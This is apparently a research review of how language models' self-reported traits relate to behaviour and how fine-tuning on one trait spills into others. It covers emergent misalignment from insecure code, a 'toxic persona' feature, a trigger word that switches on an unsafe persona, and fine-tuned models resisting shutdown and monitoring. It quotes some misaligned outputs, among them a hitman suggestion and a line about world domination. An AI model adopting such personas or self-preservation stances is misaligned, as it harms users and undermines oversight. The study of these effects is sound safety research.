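Perhaps the Big Five are simply the wrong traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things that models vary in, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 agree-or-disagree statements produced five traits:

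- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- **Deference:** keeping to the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

The five traits reappeared when Contreras split the runs in half, and mostly reappeared when he left out one developer at a time. None clearly correlated with any Big Five trait.

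Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how well the models' self-descriptions matched the human ratings, and how well the human and language-model raters agreed.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
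| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The result for guardedness is the most informative because raters agreed most about that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, but even its correlation of 0.40 isn't clearly different from zero with only 25 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

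Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but leaves the other four between −0.18 and 0.26. A bigger worry is that models may answer questionnaires in a manner they don't use in conversation. On Contreras's 60 other items, models chose a reply to an imagined user, and their ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the statements.

The links between the new traits are unstable too. On the same questionnaire, deference and guardedness were almost unrelated in the factor analysis (0.09), but the models' average scores on them correlated at −0.64. The second figure seems to show that models which stick to their instructions are less cautious about what they help with, but the models' self-descriptions didn't match what human raters saw on either trait.

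Using language models as judges doesn't solve the problem. Models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a study that checks a model's self-description against another model's ratings could confirm a trait that people don't see.

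### The case for asking anyway

Some researchers still find the answers useful. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) argues that models have coherent and fairly stable profiles, though it didn't check them against behaviour. Stability alone is weak evidence that the answers are useful, since a stable response bias also produces a stable profile.

A better argument is that researchers' questions have been too general. Even in people, broad traits predict particular behaviours only loosely. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with *The Personality Illusion*, instead asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards the exact task that followed, such as whether they intended to turn cards over carefully. When the questions and task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated at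 0.40 on average with risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty about confidence, which is close to the correlation for similar questions in people, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing.

Answers predicted behaviour much less well when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07, apparently because the sycophancy questions had hinted at how to behave. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive overall correlation between answers and behaviour. For stereotyping, the correlation was negative in both set-ups, so stronger intentions to be unbiased went with more biased answers.

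Researchers can also use questionnaires to check whether a prompt or training has changed how a model describes itself. *FATE-5* (2026), a method for giving models chosen levels of the Big Five traits, uses one set of questionnaires for training and another for testing, and also evaluates the model's dialogue. Questionnaires could also be used to study how models describe themselves when they have turned malicious after training, a topic discussed later.

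Questionnaire answers are much less useful for studying trait correlations. A questionnaire could show that models that describe themselves as careless also describe themselves as callous, provided it balanced statements worded for and against each trait and controlled for the tendency to give admirable answers. To learn whether careless models actually treat people worse, researchers would have to measure both carelessness and harm in the models' behavior.

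## When training changes one trait, which others change with it?

Training a language model to show more of one trait usually changes many of its other traits, typically by about a quarter as much. Human trait correlations predict these side effects only weakly. Two methods that use no psychology predict them much better: assuming that the same training has the same effects on a different model, or assuming that all training has much the same side effects. Some results are the opposite of the human pattern. In one study, models trained to cooperate became less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

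### Raising one trait at a time

That study, by Hunter and colleagues, covers 24 traits. They include familiar ones, such as agreeableness, narcissism and spitefulness, and others that matter mainly in AI, such as sycophancy, self-preservation and claiming to be sentient. Some are styles of moral reasoning, such as deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties.

The researchers raised each trait in four ways. They prompted the model, either by telling it to show the trait or by putting eight example answers before each question. They also trained it, either by supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the high-scoring ones become more likely. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

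Not every method suited every model, which left 240 attempts. The researchers excluded 24 of them because the trait being trained barely rose. Supervised fine-tuning never made a model clearly more neurotic, and it made only the base model clearly more agreeable, perhaps because the other two models already scored near the top of the scale.

Another language model scored the answers. It first checked whether an answer gave any evidence about the trait and then rated it from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues stretched the ends of this scale by converting each score s to

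ln[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)]

After the conversion, a rise from 90 to 99 counts more than five times as much as a rise from 50 to 59. They averaged the converted scores over at least 100 test questions for each trait and divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers. Spillover is this average after the change minus the average before it. A spillover of 0.5 means the average answer rose by half a standard deviation.

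The training examples could create false spillover. If the cooperative answers are also kinder than the uncooperative ones, a model trained on them learns kindness directly. Hunter and colleagues therefore wrote a high-trait and a low-trait answer to every question and scored both on all the other traits. They removed questions whose two answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait, then had a model rewrite those questions or produce new ones. A question could still mix the intended trait with one other, and they acknowledge that their examples never isolate a single trait.

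### A forecast from human psychology

To test whether models follow the human pattern, the researchers needed a human correlation for every pair of traits. Nobody has measured all 24 traits in the same people, and some, such as claiming superintelligence, hardly exist in people, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 construct the correlations.

Claude received a written guide that matched the traits to human ones and listed correlations from published research. The guide covered only 27 of the 276 possible pairs, some with a number and others with only an argument. To fill in the rest, Claude rated each trait on six dimensions, including dishonesty, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The forecast for the effect of training trait A on trait B was

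forecast = 0.8 × cosine(A's ratings, B's ratings) × w(A) × w(B)

The weights w are below 1 for traits with no close human equivalent. For example, if both weights are 1 and the cosine is −0.75, the forecast is −0.60.

The result is an informed guess about human correlations. If it fails, either the models differ from people or Claude's ratings were wrong. Claude could also read the test questions and scoring rules, so if the guess succeeds, the reason might be similar scoring rules more than human psychology.

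### How well did the forecast do?

The table compares several ways of predicting the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. The figures are rank correlations, which depend on the order of the effects, from most negative to most positive, but not on their size.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with observed spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average side effect of training other traits in the same model | 0.58 |
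| Telling the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude's judgement, with no theory given | about 0.35 |
| Training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Human psychology | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of training B on A | 0.18 |

A side effect that the human forecast places above the median has about a 61% chance of actually being above it, according to Dunlap's formula adjusted for rank correlations. Using the results from the other models raises the chance to 76%.

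The human forecast did somewhat better, at 0.41, on the pairs with the strongest support in human research. But this figure comes from only 58 effects, so its margin of error easily includes 0.32. Claude also did about as well with no theory as with the psychology guide, so these results don't show that human correlations add anything to a sensible guess about which traits are alike.

The 0.71 is also hard to interpret. All three models learned from the same 50 examples of each trait, so any quirk in those examples would affect all of them. The figure is useful for predicting the effects of training on a dataset, but it is weaker evidence that traits are structured the same way in all three models.

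Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found that similarity in meaning is a poor predictor of which values change together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, they studied 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They trained four base models on 49 of the values, one at a time, and measured the effects on all 66. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with spillover, the effect that training on one value had on the other. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied the values raised the correlation to as much as 0.45. Similarity inside a model therefore helps predict the effects of training, but only to a limited extent.

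The spread of a single trait from one topic to another is far more regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. The results lay close to the line

Φ⁻¹(unsafe share on the new topic) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(unsafe share on the trained topic)

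Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For medicine and home repairs, one line fitted all five models almost perfectly (R² = 0.97). Predictions for models left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. So it is fairly easy to predict how far a trait will spread across topics, but much harder to predict which other traits will change with it.

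### Cooperation without kindness

Averaged across the models, cooperation training lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. It raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. The forecast based on human traits was that this training would make models kinder, because cooperation is part of agreeableness in people. The forecast and the results for this training correlated at −0.44.

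Perhaps a model trained to cooperate goes along with whatever a user wants. In the French obedience experiment described earlier, the more agreeable participants were willing to give stronger shocks. But this hypothesis doesn't explain why the models became less agreeable.

Part of the result is probably a general effect of fine-tuning. Averaged over all the traits Hunter and colleagues trained, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's care for the user by 0.99 and raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. Cooperation training lowered care by no more than that average. The rise in harmful compliance was larger than average and appeared in all three models, but it could still be due to something peculiar to the 50 cooperation examples.

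A very different kind of cooperation training had different side effects. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose copies worked in teams of up to nine, with every member receiving the same reward for the team's results. The model didn't become more willing to take part in harm. At every stage of training, at least 99% of simulated engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report, and no agent joined a cyberattack when other agents urged it to. In a game between two teams, the share of tokens agents used to hurt the other team fell from 56% to 10–12%.

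In the cyberattack tests, the agents also stopped telling humans about problems. An agent alerted the evaluation team in 77% of these tests early in training and in none by the end. In the test with the safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. The researchers had no comparison model trained alone on the same tasks, so the shared reward may not have caused these changes. Still, the results suggest that "cooperation" is too broad a label to predict much, because working well with other agents and obeying a user are different habits.

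Training models to be warm can have similar drawbacks. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such models also became more sycophantic, even though the instructions for creating the warmer answers said to keep the facts unchanged. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on empathetic conversations made three of four models easier to trick into breaking their safety rules. Training on conversations conditioned on a disagreeable persona kept the models at least as safe as before, without making them colder. Friendly examples may teach a model to give in to people, which is only one part of agreeableness.

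Training models to be sycophantic doesn't always lead to worse behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that such training did not increase misalignment.

### Honesty, narcissism and spite

Unlike correlations, many of Hunter and colleagues' side effects ran mostly one way. The table shows some of the clearest cases.

| Trained trait | Measured trait | Human forecast | Observed |
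|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | Narcissism | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty-Humility | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty-Humility | −0.74 | −0.04 |
| Narcissism | Spite | 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.05 |
| Acquiring resources | Spite | 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.17 |
| Power-seeking | Spite | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.12 |

Training a model to be more honest and humble made it less narcissistic, almost exactly as forecast, but training it to be more narcissistic barely changed its Honesty-Humility. Perhaps this is because a modest answer can't also be boastful, but a model that boasts in one answer may still admit a mistake in another. The −0.59 figure appears to come from only two models, because fine-tuning failed to raise Honesty-Humility in Qwen3.5-9B.

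The effects were just as lopsided for spite. Training for the other dark traits hardly raised it, but training for spite raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. The human forecast correlated at 0.63 with the effects of spite training and at −0.26 with the effects of other training on spite. These results are evidence against one common core producing all the dark traits in models, because raising any of them should then have raised the rest.

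Part of this could be because one trait is more common than the other. Suppose a model has learned about 100 characters, of whom 20 are power-hungry and 4 are spiteful, including 3 who are both. Learning that a character is spiteful raises the chance that he is power-hungry from 20% to 75%, while learning that he is power-hungry raises the chance that he is spiteful only from 4% to 15%. The stretched scoring scale would shrink this difference but not remove it.

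The asymmetry may also depend on how researchers train the model. With reinforcement learning, the reverse effect predicted spillover at 0.56, compared with 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' values were fairly symmetric too. They correlated their table of effects with a version that replaced each effect by the average of its two directions, and got 0.89. If r is the correlation between an effect and its reverse, we should expect

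0.89 ≈ √[(1 + r) / 2]

so r is about 0.58.

A different experiment seems to support a common dark core. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models to give the most extreme answer to every statement in human questionnaires for Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. They then gave the models a different questionnaire, which measures all three traits from 1 to 5. The table shows how far the average scores rose above those of the original models.

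| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 1.49 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Narcissism | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Psychopathy | 1.23 | 0.79 | 1.42 |

Training on any of the three traits raised all three. Training on narcissism raised psychopathy more than it raised narcissism. In hypothetical choices, the original models endorsed 22% of harmful actions that no common moral theory would justify, while the three kinds of trained model endorsed 40% to 54%.

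The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure spite. Their test shared no statements with the training questionnaires, but the meanings overlap a great deal, which is the kind of overlap Hunter and colleagues tried to filter out. Lulla and colleagues use a study of 318 adults to argue that their language models mirror people. That comparison is weak for narcissism, because their statistical model of the human data predicted people's narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average would have.

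### Models that claim to be conscious

Of the seemingly harmless traits in Hunter and colleagues' study, claiming to be sentient had the largest effect on a worrying trait, raising self-preservation by 1.10.

*The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026) had already found something similar. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), models fine-tuned on text in which the speaker claims to be conscious expressed sadness about being shut down, disliked having their reasoning monitored, wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these views appeared in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models stayed cooperative and helpful on practical tasks.

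This cluster has no clear human counterpart. Practically everyone would claim to be conscious, and a correlation is undefined when everyone has the same score, so we can't say whether models have preserved, amplified or invented the link. The nearest human trait in Hunter and colleagues' guide was a tendency for people to exaggerate their abilities, which doesn't obviously make them more afraid of death.

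The models may instead be working out what a description of themselves implies. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights (its internal numbers) or the running program. They removed anything from these statements that expressed a preference or a value. Models that learned "I am my weights" became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of those weights, and models that learned "I am this running program" became 52 points more likely to reject ending it.

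Of the 20 effects on things the models had not learned to identify with, 14 were negative, meaning the training made those models more willing to give these things up. A general trait of self-preservation would not produce this pattern, because it should make models resist every kind of change. All of these tests used hypothetical choices, and Hao and Ho didn't train models to claim consciousness, so their explanation may not cover the whole cluster.

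### Side effects of training on anything

Some traits shifted no matter which trait Hunter and colleagues trained. They call this drift and measure it as how much a trait changes, on average, when another trait is trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and lowered care for the user.

Fine-tuning may partly undo the post-training that turned the model into an assistant. Across the 24 traits, Qwen3.5-9B's drift correlated at 0.88 with how its base version differs from the assistant version. The correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the middle.

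To separate the effects of fine-tuning itself from those of the traits being trained, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on three neutral datasets, built the same way but not meant to raise any trait. Neutral training changed Qwen3.5-9B's traits about half as much as typical spillover did. For example, care for the user fell by 0.34 under neutral training, compared with 0.99 for drift. Across the three models, drift and the neutral changes correlated at 0.46. Some drift therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, and the rest may come from features that the trait examples share.

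Training examples can also pass on the traits of the model that wrote them, along with the intended trait. In an earlier version of the study, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers from three other models. Its traits moved towards those of the model that had written the answers. The match was very close for Qwen3-8B (a correlation of 0.90) and weaker for GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), but no better than chance for Nemotron (0.38).

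Neutral training has also had side effects elsewhere. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked models' preferences for particular animals during training on data that favoured none. The preferences fluctuated irregularly, and stronger ones tended to move more (a correlation of 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in the other). But *Objective Matters* (2026) found that after training on harmless tasks, changes in Dark Triad scores were mostly within the margin of error.

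A large shift in a model's traits does not always make it dangerous. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared training on reckless advice about extreme sports with training on safe answers to the same questions. Training on the safe answers shifted the traits of the Llama and Qwen models 72% and 65% as far, respectively, as training on the reckless advice. Yet across all four models tested, safe training produced misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after reckless training. If training one trait also changes another, that is evidence of a link between them only if the second trait changes more than it would under comparable neutral training.

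### Three groups of traits

Hunter and colleagues also treated the altered versions of each model as if they were a group of people. Each group had between 73 and 89 members, one for each successful attempt to raise or lower a trait. A factor analysis of 19 traits found three sets that tended to rise and fall together in all three models:

- narcissism, power-seeking, acquiring resources, risk-taking, sycophancy, and claims of superintelligence or sentience
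- agreeableness, virtue ethics, and care for users and animals, with punitiveness, spite and neuroticism at the opposite end
- Honesty-Humility, cooperation and deontological ethics

In people, Honesty-Humility is nearly the opposite of the Dark Factor. In these models, narcissism, spite and Honesty-Humility belong to three different sets, which is further evidence against a single dark core. Cooperation is also separate from agreeableness, which is consistent with the unexpected results of cooperation training.

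These sets are less certain than they look. The method requires the three factors to be uncorrelated, so it can't reveal a broader factor behind them. When the researchers used only the models in which fine-tuning had raised a trait, the data supported just one or two factors. The results also depend on which traits were chosen, and training more kinds of boastfulness would have made boastfulness look more important. The sets don't reliably predict what training will do, either. Virtue ethics is in the same set as agreeableness, yet training a model for virtue ethics raised spite by 0.56.

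In some studies, values in language models do seem to be related to each other as they are in humans. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that when researchers steered models towards one value, the values most affected were mostly its neighbours on this circle.

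### Are the side effects stronger than in people?

Where the human forecast was sizeable, the observed effect was typically only 0.63 times as large. The forecast and the results are in different units, so comparing their sizes can't establish whether this contradicts the earlier finding that models exaggerate human correlations when they simulate people, although it appears to.

In people, if both traits are in standard units, the correlation is the average difference in one trait for each unit of difference in the other. The nearest equivalent for training is

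slope = change in the other trait / change in the trained trait

Honesty-Humility training lowered narcissism by 0.59. Whether this effect is stronger than the human correlation of about −0.40 depends on how much the training raised Honesty-Humility itself. A rise of 1 would give a slope of −0.59, which is stronger, but a rise of 3 would give only −0.20. Even then the units would differ, because Hunter and colleagues measure changes against the spread of individual answers from altered models, while the human correlation uses the spread between people.

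The slopes for Lulla and colleagues' models, calculated from the table above, range from 0.56 to 1.15, while the dark traits correlate at 0.25 to 0.50 in people. If the three scales vary about equally in people, the links are stronger in the models than in people. But these are questionnaire scores, and a general shift towards villainous answers would raise all three.

In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested how changing one trait affects others, using prompts rather than training. They told three models to be high or low on each HEXACO trait and had them fill in the HEXACO questionnaire. They then divided the change in each other trait by the change in the intended trait and compared the results with matching slopes from 25,914 people.

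On average across traits, the changes in other traits partly followed the human pattern when the prompt lowered a trait such as honesty, with a cosine of 0.55 to 0.57. When the prompt raised a trait, the match disappeared or reversed, with cosines from −0.29 to about zero. Blas and colleagues, who changed models' internal activity directly, found the expected human pattern in 46% of the cases they could test.

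### Conscientiousness and carelessness

Hunter and colleagues' 24 traits don't include conscientiousness or carelessness. An earlier version of the study included effort, which is close to diligence, but the final version dropped it. The nearest remaining trait is procedural fidelity, which means sticking to established procedures even when an exception seems reasonable. Another trait, weighing possible outcomes by their probability, is a little like thinking before acting.

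The human forecast correlated at only 0.18 with side effects on procedural fidelity and 0.12 with side effects on weighing outcomes, compared with between 0.49 and 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence. The study therefore gives little support for using human correlations to predict what will make a model more or less careful.

This gap is serious because conscientiousness seems to be central to how models represent character. *The Assistant Axis* reports that, inside three models, the main dimension along which representations of traits differ runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive. The traits expected of the assistant lie towards the conscientious end.

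In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), steering models towards agreeableness, rather than away from it, improved their anger management and ethical competence but made them worse at several tasks that required self-direction and getting things done. This is a reason to doubt that making a model kinder will also make it more diligent, although the two traits are correlated in people.

The most direct evidence on antisocial traits and conscientiousness comes from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tested a model whose unsafe behaviour could be switched on by putting an invented word in its instructions. With the word present, all three Dark Triad scores rose almost to the maximum on a multiple-choice personality test, while conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, both of which match the human pattern. But the word switches on a whole unsafe persona, so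 we can't tell from this result whether training a model to be merely careless would also make it malicious.

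## Why does training on insecure code make a model malicious, and do people work the same way?

The most likely reason training on insecure code makes a model malicious is that the examples look like the work of someone who plants security holes on purpose. GPT-4o doesn't become malicious in the same way when it is trained on examples in which the user asks for insecure code. This explanation doesn't require careless people to be malicious, because flaws in every answer suggest intent. But it leaves a lot unexplained. The models' talk of enslaving humanity probably comes more from fictional villains than from real saboteurs, and some of the retrained models act harmfully while describing themselves as harmless.

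### The experiments and their controls

In the training examples that Betley and colleagues used, a user asks for help with an ordinary programming task, and the assistant answers with code that has a security hole, without mentioning it. In one example, the user wants a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer read or change the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

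Its answers to other questions changed too. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and told a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them woozy.

How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. GPT-4o's 20% came from eight selected questions. On those same questions, the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% and weaker models stayed close to zero. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

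Betley and colleagues compared these models with three control groups:

- **Secure code.** Models trained on secure answers to similar tasks did not become broadly misaligned.
- **Jailbreaking.** Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't volunteer malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests.
- **Requested insecure code.** Here the answers were the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models didn't become broadly misaligned either.

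The control in which the user asks for insecure code is the most informative, because the code is identical and only the apparent reason for writing it differs. If training on insecure code were enough to make a model malicious, both versions should have done so.

The control doesn't always work in smaller models. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions, the unexplained insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the GPT-4o result. A more sensitive measurement did find a small effect of intent. In the first step of training, the unexplained code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% harder than the educational version did, but ordinary harmless conversations pushed it harder still. So the evidence that apparent intent matters is good for GPT-4o but weak for this smaller model.

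Training data can have this effect without containing any code or advice. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue about 15,000 sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The new copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Sequences GPT-4o wrote without the instruction had almost no effect.

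### A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder to split that activity into 2.1 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They found the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful training, then steered the model with each one to see which changed its behaviour.

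Wang and colleagues call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona." It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell an assistant to play a rule-breaking character. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made 57% of answers misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. In the main experiments, how much the feature's activation rose during training was enough to tell every misaligned model from the others.

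Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, gave more direct evidence. After the researchers rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for writing insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

The toxic persona feature explains only part of what harmful training changes. Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm, satire or descriptions of what not to do. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts in 54% of the relevant tests but never made it get facts wrong, whereas models trained on bad advice got facts wrong in 61% to 92% of the relevant tests.

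### How flawed code can point to malice

According to the persona selection model, writing insecure code is linked to harming humans because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other" (Marks et al.).

We can turn this idea into a calculation with Bayes' rule. Suppose that 89.9% of programmers are competent, 10% are careless and 0.1% are malicious. Suppose also that the chance of a security flaw in any one task is 0.01 for a competent programmer, 0.3 for a careless one and 0.95 for a malicious one. These figures are made up. If the tasks are independent, then after n flawed answers in a row

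P(type given n flaws) = P(type) × (chance of a flaw)ⁿ / total over all three types

| Flawed answers in a row | Competent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 75.1% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 75.9% | 24.1% |
| 10 | about 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

After one flawed answer, the programmer is probably careless. After four, malice is as likely as carelessness, and after ten it is almost certain. None of the careless programmers in this example is malicious, so the flaws are evidence of malice only because malicious programmers produce them more reliably.

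In this population, writing flawed code on a single task correlates with malice at 0.15. A model that had learned this weak correlation accurately could still assign malice a probability near 1, because the training data repeats the evidence 6,000 times.

The calculation also predicts the effect of mixing good and bad examples. With thousands of examples, the starting percentages hardly matter. A set with flaws in 9% to 70% of its answers best fits a careless programmer, and a set with flaws in more than 70% best fits a malicious one. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned once 75% of the examples were insecure. The agreement is partly luck, because the figures in the calculation are invented. For bad health advice, 25% was enough. Perhaps well-meaning advisers give dangerous health advice less often than well-meaning programmers write insecure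 code, but an explanation that we can adjust so easily after seeing the results is hard to refute.

Assuming that tasks are independent is a serious weakness, because a programmer who never learned to store passwords safely will make the same mistake every time. Suppose that 1% of all programmers, all from the careless group, are ignorant in this way and produce flaws as reliably as the malicious ones. Ten flawed answers then raise the probability of malice to only about 9%, and more flaws don't raise it further. Such programmers are probably common, judging by the freelancers in the password study. We would therefore have to use the kind of flaw, rather than the number, to distinguish ignorance from malice. Leaving out a protection is a typical beginner's mistake, whereas adding an unnecessary line that opens a file to everyone looks more deliberate.

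Training also doesn't follow Bayes' rule. In the calculation, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice over competence by 95, and each flawless answer divides them by about 20. So cancelling 6,000 flawed answers should take more than 9,000 flawless ones. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce their model's rate of misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1%.

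One possible reason is that the later training hides the malicious character without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when its instructions resembled those for a coding task, it again gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

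*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if models have learned different things about who gives which kind of answer, but this variation makes the effect of a new dataset harder to predict.

### Careless or malicious training data?

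A direct test would compare training on honest mistakes with training on sabotage. Wang and colleagues came close. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to questions on topics such as health and car repair, then trained models on them. For the four topics with detailed results, 56% to 62% of answers were misaligned after training on obvious errors, and 60% to 71% after training on subtle ones. If the subtle errors had looked like honest mistakes, we would expect them to cause less misalignment than the obvious ones.

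But the obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Models trained on them gave more absurd answers, which the researchers scored as incoherent instead of misaligned. This could account for the small difference. Besides, an adviser who is subtly wrong every time doesn't look honest.

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real mistakes. They used 6,000 insecure functions that human programmers had written for public software, presumably mostly by accident, and about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions. Among the models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona was not very active. We would expect this if honest mistakes don't suggest malice.

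However, the effect may have been weak because people wrote the data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained three models on web pages lightly reformatted as answers to questions. The pages strongly activated misalignment features, and many were about villains and domination. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and the model with that rate was incoherent about a third of the time. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. If human-written text about villains barely makes a model malicious, we can learn little about carelessness from the weak effect of human-written bugs. The bugs also came without the surrounding code, so they may have been hard to recognise as flaws.

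Nadaf showed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. When he added the reckless pattern to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. This is some evidence that recklessness and broad misalignment are closely linked in this model. But the instructions described dangerous recklessness, which is closer to indifference than to absent-mindedness.

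A fairer experiment would have the same model write two sets of code with the same flaws. Comments in one set would show that the programmer believes the code is safe, like the freelancer who trusted Base64, while comments in the other would show that the programmer knows it isn't. If models trained on the two sets became equally malicious, apparent intent would matter much less than the persona selection model implies.

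### From malice to world domination

Even if the training data shows that the programmer is malicious, it doesn't show that he wants AI to enslave humanity. Real people who plant security holes presumably want money, revenge or access to a system. But people who cheat their employer also tend to mistreat their colleagues, so it is reasonable to expect a saboteur to be unpleasant in other ways. No study described here compares the models with real saboteurs, though.

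Fiction is a more plausible source for the grander ambitions. Vetter and colleagues found 25 features across four openly available models that could each make their model misaligned. For 23 of them, they searched a million web pages for the text that activated the feature most strongly. They repeatedly found text about villains, manipulation and domination, including character descriptions from fan sites. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Steering the smaller Gemma 2 9B with one of its features produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

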